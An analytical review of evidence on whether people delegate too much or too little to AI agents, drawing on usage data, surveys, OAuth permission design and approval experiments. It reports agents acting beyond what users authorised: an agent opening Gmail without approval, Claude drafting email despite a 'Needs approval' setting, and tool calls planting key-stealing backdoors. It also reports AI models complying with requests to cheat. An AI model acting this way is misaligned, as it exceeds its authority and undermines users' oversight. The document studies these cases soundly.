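Anthropic also used its API data to compare risk with autonomy. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls on two scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 that the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions, including these:

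| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The first five rows fit the view that people oversee riskier work more closely. The last row does not, although Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. Few groups scored high on both scales, but this would be true even if risk and autonomy were unrelated, because most actions scored low on risk. If 5% of groups were high-risk and 20% were high-autonomy, only 1% would be both by chance.

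The scores are uncertain. Claude could not tell whether a trade was real or simulated, and a score of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades on its own with real money. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements. To check whether the pattern holds, people who know the systems could rate a sample of the same calls without seeing how much freedom the agent had.

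Anthropic also found that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, and if people were involved in 73% of them, as in the whole sample, more than 2,000 irreversible actions went ahead without anyone involved. If people were matching oversight to risk, that number should be much smaller. The overall percentages fit both possibilities, so a better test would be the share of irreversible calls that involved a person.

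One result seems to contradict this view. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Complexity is also a poor measure of risk. Writing a compiler in an isolated environment can do far less harm than changing one line of a live payment system. But Anthropic's examples of complex tasks also include finding unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them, where less involvement is harder to justify. Comparing risky and harmless calls of similar complexity would show whether people reduce their involvement only when the risk is low.

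In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, so the results don't depend on a model's ratings of risk. Among these developers, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing, 39% in security and compliance work, and 34% in planning. That order is sensible, but the kind of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Much of the remaining 70.3% could still reflect good judgment. One developer may trust an agent with tests because her project has reliable ones, while another trusts it only with documentation. Both would be adjusting to risk, but their adjustments would largely cancel out in the averages for each kind of work.

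The survey's findings about high-stakes work are harder to explain away. For six of seven types of action, the 65 developers on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Wu and colleagues also did not find that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated elsewhere. Those developers tended to review approval requests less closely, and their autonomy ratings had no significant link to the use of any safeguard. Wu and colleagues suggest that some may have moved their attention from approvals to monitoring, and propose testing whether people who watch agents and interrupt them also review requests less closely.

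Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews give this case more support. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read every line of code meant for a larger system. These developers adjusted their review to what the code was for, a difference that a survey with only categories such as "testing" or "planning" would miss.

### What practitioners say they would refuse

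Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about risk. They based their survey on interviews they held between June and August 2026. Of the 115 respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions; the other eight had not noticed agents asking for permission.

| Request | Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant than other requests | 98.1% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
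| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |
| Administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |

These answers are the clearest evidence that practitioners distinguish between risks. Most also consider the setting, with 82.2% more willing to grant access in an isolated environment and 67.3% less willing when a request did not fit the task. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for deciding when a coding agent should check in, also reports that developers do not want a uniform level of control.

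Respondents' accounts of how they handle permission requests are less reassuring. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. People who skim may still slow down for a dangerous request, and 76.6% of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But they first have to notice that the request is dangerous. Of the 107 respondents, 66 said they would never grant access to sensitive data but only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 15 had a firm limit without reporting the careful reading needed to enforce it.

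Their oversight after granting permission was also mixed. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 40.2% let them run with little active monitoring. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people reported both. They may watch some tasks and leave others alone. One interviewee, for example, left an agent alone to write unit tests within a single folder. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. But time pressure can override this. One interviewee facing a three-hour deadline described letting the agent generate the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

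The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and online communities, so they may care more about permissions than most users. They also described their limits in a questionnaire that explicitly mentioned "sensitive data". At work, an agent may get the same access through a request to run a script, or through a standing rule that allows every Python command without a prompt. Someone could therefore sincerely answer "never" after already allowing that access. Comparing respondents' answers with their saved rules and the requests they later approved would show how often this happens.

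## The case that people delegate too little

The practitioners who would never let an agent read their email may be preventing a leak, but they also give up whatever the agent could have done for them. Those who think people delegate too little argue that such losses are common and add up. On the invented figures used earlier, the physiotherapist gains an average of $1.50 from each appointment confirmation her assistant sends, so if she writes 30 a day herself, she gives up $45. She may also make more mistakes than the assistant, such as booking two patients into one slot.

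When an agent deletes a project, its user may complain in public, but people rarely notice or report an hour spent on work that an agent could have done. Collections of incidents therefore contain misuse but almost no disuse, and most of the evidence that people delegate too little comes from experiments.

### Losing confidence in a model after seeing its errors

The best-known experiments concern statistical models, not agents. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to use application data to predict how well past business students had done. The first of five studies randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were, a second saw a model's predictions and errors, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their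 own predictions or the model's.

The model missed by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by nearly 27, so relying on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. In two other studies, with 1,446 people in all, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, and people's errors were about twice as large as the model's.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that tested this effect. Of those who saw both the model's and a human's predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had seen none of its results, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own larger errors hardly changed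 their confidence in themselves.

It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model that misses by 22 points, but not to ignore that the alternative misses by more. Some participants may have wanted to make the predictions themselves and thought this worth 40 cents. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) includes a desire for agency among the causes. That desire can't be the only cause, because the effect also appeared in a study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions.

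People are more willing to use a model if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people predict students' scores on a maths test and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles. The size of the adjustment made little difference in a second study of 816 people, where 71% chose the model if they could adjust its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 68% if they could adjust them by up to two, and 47% if they could not adjust them. People with some control also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model.

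An approval step may have the same effect on users of agents. Someone who would not let an agent send email unseen might let it write replies for her to approve, and save time even if she rarely changes a word. Permission prompts could then be useful because they make people more willing to delegate, regardless of how many mistakes they catch. But if control over two percentile points was enough to persuade people, a prompt that stops almost nothing harmful might falsely reassure them.

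### Preferring an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same nearly perfect advice and could then revise their guesses. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice they thought was algorithmic when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to guess the attraction result expected people to rely more on human advice.

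Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Most were weighing it against other people's judgement rather than their own, and they could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked. One of the experiments reused the airline task without showing anyone the model's past results. In it, 88% of people preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. People in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform were also fairly willing to use it.

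Some results support the view that people delegate too little. In one experiment, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses. Participants should have adopted it almost entirely, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it. In another, 70 national security professionals gave less weight to advice than members of the public did, whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

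Expertise seems to have the opposite effect in Claude Code, where experts let the agent do more per prompt than novices do. This may be because a programmer can test the agent's work within minutes, while a forecaster has to wait for the event.

### Choosing whether to delegate to an AI

An agent does more than advise. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes taking a system's advice from delegating a whole task to it, which may include letting it plan and act for the user. Fewer experiments have studied delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved structured delegation of decisions.

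*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to hand decisions to an AI in three kinds of task, involving grammar, travel and questions about images. The more accurate they believed the AI to be, the more likely they were to delegate. This belief mattered least for the image questions, where people delegated a lot anyway. People who trusted automation in general also delegated more, while knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

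So people's choices followed how accurate they believed the AI was, but calibration also requires those beliefs to be accurate. If they are wrong, people will delegate the wrong tasks even when their reasoning is sensible. This can happen even when people see the results, because, like Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they may learn more from the model's errors than from their own.

Wrong beliefs can also lead people to delegate too much. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports evidence that people project human traits, and their own, onto AI. It then considers someone who can either delegate a decision without effort or work to understand it. If she wrongly expects the AI to choose as she would, she may delegate to avoid that work and get an outcome she would have rejected. People may also delegate more readily to an agent than to a colleague because, as *Collaborating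 with AI Agents* (2025) argues, they have no relationship with the agent to protect.

People sometimes have good reasons to keep a task that an agent could do well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes simulations of a game in which delegating to a ready-made agent worked best in the long run. Yet after a related experiment, most participants said they would rather play themselves. The review suggests this may be because some players ended up with much more than others. A player who came out behind may reasonably care more about her own share than the average. In other cases the activity itself matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which people who published text ghostwritten by AI felt less ownership of it.

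Researchers could test more directly whether people delegate too little by giving an agent a random sample of the tasks people keep for themselves. They could then compare people's errors and total time with the agent's, including the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues most directly that people hold AI agents back, describing a "deployment overhang" in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One of its reasons is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. This suggests that something besides the models' ability limited the length of turns, but not that longer turns would have gone well.

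Anthropic also compares its data with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The two figures measure different things. The five hours are how long a skilled person would need, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty and calls the model's time horizon. The 42 minutes are how long the agent worked. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times faster would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would eliminate the gap.

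A short turn may also just mean that the task was small. A user who asks for a one-line fix and gets it in 45 seconds has not withheld any autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them. But in the main text it concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

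A 50% success rate may sound too low for delegation, but that depends on what failure costs. Suppose a task would take the user T hours, the agent succeeds with probability s, and instructing it and checking its work takes V hours. If she catches every failure and then does the task herself, delegating takes V + (1 − s) × T hours on average. This saves time when

V < s × T.

For a five-hour task and a 50% success rate, delegating pays as long as instructions and checking take less than two and a half hours. But she may not catch every failure. If she catches a share c and each one she misses costs her L hours, the average cost of delegating is

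V + (1 − s) × (c × T + (1 − c) × L).

The invented cases below all concern a five-hour task that takes one hour to instruct and check.

| Agent's success rate (s) | Failures caught (c) | Cost of a missed failure (L) | Average cost of delegating | Compared with doing it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | – | 3.5 hours | Saves 1.5 hours |
| 50% | 80% | 10 hours | 4 hours | Saves 1 hour |
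| 50% | 80% | 100 hours | 13 hours | Loses 8 hours |
| 98% | 80% | 100 hours | 1.5 hours | Saves 3.5 hours |

The overhang argument works well for the first two cases, such as a prototype that the user can test and throw away. It fails for the third, where the same agent does the same amount of work but an undetected mistake has serious consequences. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main time-horizon researchers similarly argues that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. METR can't yet measure time horizons at a 99% success rate, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

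An agent with an overall success rate of 50% can also be reliable on some tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can avoid many of the failures by delegating only the tasks it does reliably, if they can learn which those are.

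The test tasks are easier to delegate than much real work. They are self-contained, an automatic check can score them, and mistakes have no consequences outside the test. Most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. In a follow-up, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading and using a screen. At that rate, five hours would shrink to between three and seven and a half minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to a physiotherapist whose software agent has to click through a booking program.

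Models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Faisal was covering METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did worse on the update's tasks that require judgement. When they designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The case for delegating more is therefore strongest for work that people can check easily.

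The case that people delegate too little may be especially strong for short programming tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. A developer who trusts an agent with three-minute tasks therefore has little reason to withhold similar half-hour ones, if she can check the results and a mistake would do no more harm.

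A user may want an agent to stop and ask even when it could safely do more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something designers can set independently of capability, so a capable agent can still have little freedom. A gap between what agents can do and what people let them do is a problem only if closing it would be worth the risk.

### Delegating a task and granting access

People can delegate too little work while granting too much access. The physiotherapist might write every reply herself, while an assistant she installed to suggest free slots can read and delete all her mail. This exposes her patients' letters and gives her very little help. The broad standing rules and short turns in Claude Code may mean that many users also give the agent broad powers but small jobs.

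*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who were new to delegating to agents, distinguishes users' dissatisfaction with an agent's errors from their dissatisfaction when it does more than they think they authorised. A user who finds errors may need a better agent or more time to check its work, but one whose agent has gone beyond its task needs to limit its access, even if everything it produced was correct.

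Delegating more doesn't always require giving more access. A physiotherapist could have patients write to a separate address for appointments and connect her software assistant only to that mailbox and her calendar. It could then handle every booking without seeing doctors' letters. A developer could give an agent a whole day's work on a copy of the code that contains no passwords or customer data.

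Some tasks need wide access. An assistant can't sort a physiotherapist's main inbox without reading it, so she has to weigh the time saved against the harm it could do by misusing or leaking what it reads. She may be right to sort the inbox herself even if the assistant would make fewer sorting mistakes.

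## The case that platforms and developers set the limits

Those who blame platforms and developers argue that users mostly accept or reject bundles of permissions that somebody else designed. Google has no scope for reading only the emails about appointments, and the assistant's developer chose which of Google's scopes to request. The physiotherapist could keep doctors' letters from her assistant by giving it a separate mailbox, but she would be working around the permissions on offer. When an app ends up with more access than it needs, these critics therefore look for a design fault before they blame a careless user.

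Bundled permissions can lead even a careful user to grant too much access. Suppose a scheduling app saves the physiotherapist $100 a month. The access it needs carries an expected loss of $5 a month, and the app also requests access it doesn't need, which adds an expected loss of $20. If she has to accept everything or nothing, she should connect the app, because she still gains $75. She would gain $95 if she could refuse the extra access, so the bundle costs her $20 a month.

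Bundled permissions can also make people delegate too little. If the extra access carried an expected loss of $120, she would be right to refuse the app, but she would give up the $95. We can't tell a user's error from a designer's without knowing whether the user could have granted less access.

### What Google users had connected in 2021

For a long time, most apps did not let users choose which permissions to grant. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users in spring 2021, when popular apps still used all-or-nothing consent, and brought 214 of them back for a second survey. These participants installed a browser extension that read the Google page listing their connected apps, so the researchers could ask each person about their newest app, their oldest and one picked at random.

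Two thirds of the 214 people surveyed (143) had at least one third-party app connected, and these 143 had six on average. Of them, 33% could not remember authorising at least one of the apps in the survey, and 49% had not known that at least one of the apps could access their account.

Users worried more about apps seeing their basic personal details than about apps having access to their email. Thirty-nine percent were at least moderately concerned about the permission to see personal information, including anything they had made public. For each of the other five most common permissions, including one that let an app read, send and permanently delete all of a user's email, over 70% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all.

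Perceived need may explain this result, even though an app that can delete someone's email can do far more damage than one that can see her name. Participants rated the email permission as the most necessary of the six and the personal details as the least. Someone who connects a mail program expects it to handle mail, but may reasonably wonder why a game wants her profile. People also rated only the permissions that their own apps held, so the email figure excludes anyone too worried to connect a mail program.

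Another reason, Balash and colleagues suggest, is that people extend their trust in Google to any app that connects to it. One participant wrote that an app "must be okay since it partnered with Google", although there was no such partnership. The idea is plausible but has little direct support, because the researchers found it in only seven answers to one question and four to another.

Of the participants who had connected apps, 80% rarely or never reviewed them. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app, and 52% wanted to change which parts of their account at least one app could access, but Google's page didn't let them make that change. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access.

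People wanted to keep apps that they had used within the last month or found beneficial. The number of permissions an app held made no detectable difference. This could be because users don't care how much access an app has, or because they must either accept all of an app's permissions or remove it. Those who wanted to change an app's access had almost six times the odds of wanting to remove it, so some of them might have kept the app if they could have limited its access.

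### What a Google user can refuse now

In *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs*, Dawes (2018) announced that Google would show users each permission in a separate dialog and let them refuse any of them. Google now lists the permissions on one screen with a checkbox for each. According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, the checkboxes appear when an app requests two or more permissions beyond basic sign-in details, or one such permission together with sign-in. If an app requests a single permission and no sign-in, users can only accept or refuse the whole request.

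The checkboxes do not cover every app. They are always on for apps registered since 2019, but developers of older apps may have to switch them on. Google also exempts some apps in firms, including those marked as trusted. In November 2025, it extended the checkboxes to published web apps and add-ons built with Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and email (Google, 2025). The change covers only new grants, so an add-on that someone authorised earlier keeps all the access it had.

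Developers can also require users to grant every permission or none. Google advises them to disable only the features that need a refused scope, but its announcement also mentions stopping a script if the user has not granted every scope. The user then sees a separate box for each scope but must still accept them all to use the script. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, openly gives developers this control. According to its *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, a user can decline a scope only if the developer has marked it as optional.

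Checkboxes let users grant some scopes and refuse others, but users can't grant part of a scope. The physiotherapist can now give an app access to her calendar and not her email, but she still can't let it read only some of her email.

Google also examines some requests before users see them. Its rules for restricted scopes, which include reading Gmail, require the developer to explain why a narrower scope would not be enough. The app must belong to a permitted type, and the developer must submit a video showing how the app uses each scope. If the data can pass through the developer's server, an outside assessor must check the system's security every year. Google exempts apps that a firm builds for its own staff and apps that a developer shares with a few people she knows.

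These rules give developers a reason to request less access. According to Nango, an app that only sends email needs Google's review but no security assessment, and an app limited to specific Drive files needs neither. But the review concerns what the app's features need, and a particular user may want only one of those features. An app that books meetings and sorts email can justify both calendar and email scopes, even for someone who only books meetings.

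Users can take access back more easily than before, but still not very precisely. A user can filter her linked apps by Google product, for example to find every app that can access Gmail, and remove the ones she doesn't want. Google's instructions cover removing all of an app's access. To end an app's email access but keep its calendar access, she would probably have to remove the app and reconnect it with the email box unchecked. Google also lets users limit how long some apps keep their access, and notifies them before it ends.

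### Apps that request more than they need

Better consent screens help only if developers request sensible scopes and providers offer them. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts, most of them from Google's marketplace for workplace software. They installed each app and compared what it requested with what it seemed to need. By their count, 50 of the 62 (81%) requested too much. An older study of 150 Facebook apps, which Balash and colleagues cite, found that 90% had unnecessary access to private data.

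Li and colleagues inferred what each app needed from the description of its functions, because they could not see the code of most apps. Two of the researchers labelled the apps independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then checked 11 randomly chosen apps more closely. Public code for three of these confirmed the labels. Zotero, which manages citations, requested control over every file in a user's Google Drive but only read and edited citations in particular documents. For the other eight, the team could see only the data that reached the browser or phone, so a company's server might have used more. The researchers also chose the 62 apps for variety rather than at random, so 81% is a poor estimate for apps in general.

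The video-calling service Zoom illustrates how several parties can contribute to one broad request for access. It shows a user's upcoming calls, adds new ones to her calendar and displays her contacts. The first two columns of the table below come from Li and colleagues, and the third is an inference from how Google divides its scopes.

| What Zoom requested | What it seems to need | Who could narrow it |
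|---|---|---|
| View, edit and delete events on all calendars | See the title, time and video link of events; create events but not delete them | Google, with a scope for creating events but not deleting them |
| See, edit and delete whole calendars | Nothing beyond the access to events | Zoom, by not requesting it |
| See, edit and permanently delete contacts | See or add contacts but not change them | Google, with a narrower scope, or the user, by refusing access to contacts |

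If the physiotherapist holds a few consultations by video, Zoom can therefore see every appointment in her calendar, including the names of patients who only come in person. She could refuse Zoom access to her contacts and lose little, but she can hide the other appointments only by keeping them in a different account.

In other cases, it is clearer whether the platform or the developer is responsible for an app's broad access. Uber offers to find flight confirmations in a user's email so that it can suggest a ride on arrival. Li and colleagues report that the only suitable permission Gmail offers is to read all messages, so Uber can't ask for less. The note-taking app Notability requests control over a user's whole Google Drive to back up its own notes. Google also offers a permission limited to specific Drive files, so Notability probably could have asked for less.

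The figure of 50 apps includes both kinds of case, because Li and colleagues compared each request with the least data the app needed, whether or not Google offered a scope that narrow. An app could therefore request the smallest scope available and still count as asking for too much. They mostly attribute the problem to scopes being too coarse, and cite the scheduling service Doodle, whose website received full details of calendar events although it only displayed when people were free. But they also mention that Google Calendar has a scope limited to free and busy times, so the fault may be at least partly Doodle's.

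Apps can also hold access for longer than they need it. Of the 62, seven needed data only once, during installation, and 36 needed it only when the user did something in the app. Only 19 had to fetch data on a schedule. But the grant lets a developer fetch data at any time, even when the user doesn't have the app open.

Requests for broad access may put people off. Li and colleagues showed 100 people requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability, with either the existing consent screen or one for OAuthHub, chosen at random. OAuthHub, the researchers' own system, filters data on the user's device and passes on only what the app needs. With the existing screen, 42.5% said they were unlikely to let Zoom connect, compared with 12% with the OAuthHub screen. Refusals fell by 56% for Uber and 78% for Notability. The OAuthHub screen also explained the filtering step by step and previewed the data, so the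 better explanation may account for some of the difference. Participants were also answering a survey and had no real meeting to join.

Over 90% of participants understood that the existing screens would give each app full access to the data. They did far better than the Android users who overlooked permissions while installing apps, perhaps because the survey made everyone look at the screens. The result suggests that people can recognise an excessive request and dislike it, which supports the view that they would choose less access if it were offered.

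### Who decides what an AI agent may do

Users of AI agents depend even more on designers, who decide which actions a user can control and who or what approves the rest. Michael and Roesner tested this on five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment, gave it access to a test mailbox or a folder if the agent supported this, and assigned it tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent could still use the mailbox or folder.

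| Agent | Who approved actions | What the user could set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, for every action that a permission covered | No approval in advance |
| Codex, a desktop agent | The user, unless she turned on an automated reviewer | One setting for all tools in a session |
| Claude Cowork | The user, when the agent asked for access to files | No way to withdraw access within an old session |
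| Claude chatbot | The user, though the software sometimes approved actions itself | Allow, ask or block for each function |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The software | No permission settings |

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards two extremes. Some ask for approval so often that users may stop reading the requests, and others leave decisions to an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control. A single company can do both. ChatGPT's chat mode would not access Gmail without approval, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

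The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting combined the two. When Claude created an email draft without asking, the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner take this as a sign of a hidden automated reviewer, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and a fixed exemption for drafts would produce the same log entry. In either case, the user could not turn the behaviour off without blocking the function.

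Users find it hard to decide how much to delegate when they can't see what an automated reviewer does. The physiotherapist can estimate what share of mistakes she catches by checking which ones she missed. But if she doesn't know when the automated reviewer has acted or what it refused, she has no basis for estimating what share it catches, and can't tell whether her own checking would add anything.

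Michael and Roesner compared 21 alternatives that researchers have proposed. Twelve reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in everyday language. Eleven express rules in a formal language or check them with formal methods, which leaves less room for interpretation. Twelve enforce rules without leaving the decision to an AI model. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, though most of the commercial agents do.

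In five of the proposals, an AI model predicts the rule from the user's request and the situation, and users cannot state one themselves. This would spare the physiotherapist many prompts, but it moves the decision from her to whoever designed the prediction system, much as a fixed bundle does.

The walkthrough covered only two companies and a few simple tasks, and the researchers could not see inside the products. Companies also change their agents often. The walkthrough is good evidence that particular controls were missing or did not work as labelled in mid-2026, but it doesn't measure how often that causes harm.

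### How the form of an instruction changes what people delegate

Designers also choose how people give instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a one as a six earned five cents extra. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to do it. In a second study of 801 people, those in the program groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

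| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which number the program should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Choose among honest, partly inflated and fully inflated reports | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

With the dial, a user can ask for profit and let the program misreport the rolls, but a user who writes explicit rules has to spell out the lie, such as "if the roll is one, report six". Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

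The percentages probably overstate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, very close to the actual result. With three sets of examples, random choice would give 33%. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the form of instruction did matter, though perhaps less than the fall from 95% to 15% suggests.

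Most AI agents take instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for the same task. By their own account, about 25% asked for some cheating, about the same share as when people set explicit rules, although outside raters put it at 40%. They did not ask for reliably more cheating from machines than from people. But without added warnings, four AI models of the time carried out between 79% and 98% of the requests for full cheating, while many of the people who received such requests refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

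The participants who turned the dial towards profit presumably wanted the money, so their cheating at dice is different from overreach. But a vague goal can also give an agent more authority than its user has thought about. If the physiotherapist tells her assistant to offer each cancelled slot to the next patient on the waiting list, she knows what it will write. If she tells it to keep her diary full, it might tell patients that their condition is urgent, without her having to decide whether that is acceptable. Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid controls that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

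### What remains up to users

None of this forces anyone to connect an app. The physiotherapist can skip Zoom's calendar feature and paste the meeting link herself. Users also override defaults, as they did when they chose to start Claude Code sessions with prompts off, though they could do so only because Anthropic offered that option.

People rarely remove access, which is the strongest evidence against putting all the blame on design. Balash and colleagues' participants could have disconnected an app at any time, and many wanted to as soon as they saw the list. Narrower scopes would have limited what a forgotten app could do, but wouldn't have stopped users from forgetting it. Google's six-month limit on unused access doesn't catch every forgotten app, because some may still be checking the mailbox.

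It is still unclear whether people would use finer choices. Google could answer much of this question by publishing how often users leave boxes empty, and whether they do so more for scopes that an app's features don't need. Because the 2025 change did not affect earlier grants, Google could also compare the access people gave the same add-on shortly before and after the checkboxes appeared. If nearly everyone still grants everything, the all-or-nothing screen was not what kept people from granting less.

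People's stated preferences are an uncertain guide. In the 2021 survey, 59% wanted to reapprove their apps once a year, which would mean six decisions a year for someone with six apps. But 53% also agreed that apps should seek approval every time they access the account, which would mean 288 requests a day from an assistant that checks for new email every five minutes.

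## Whether people refuse a harmful action when asked

Asking for approval protects people only if they can recognize harmful requests and refuse them. This is the first point where the views' predictions differ. If people approve out of habit, they will let most harmful requests through. If they adjust to risk, they will refuse a dangerous request even after approving a hundred harmless ones, and skimming the harmless ones will hardly matter.

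### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

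The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). According to Anthropic, the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

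Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of six. The commands the reviewer missed were probably also the ones that looked least alarming to people.

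Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with permission fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to make the swap. If it did not, part of the fall may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Yu and colleagues found a slower decline in real projects. Reviewers there asked for changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews of agents' code and 5.6% of their latest, though better code could also explain that decline.

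The 5% is also worrying because it is close to the rate at which Claude Code users refuse all permission prompts, about 3%. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early on, but barely distinguished between the two after 50 prompts. This comparison is rough because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also does not report how often the automated reviewer wrongly refused commands in this experiment.

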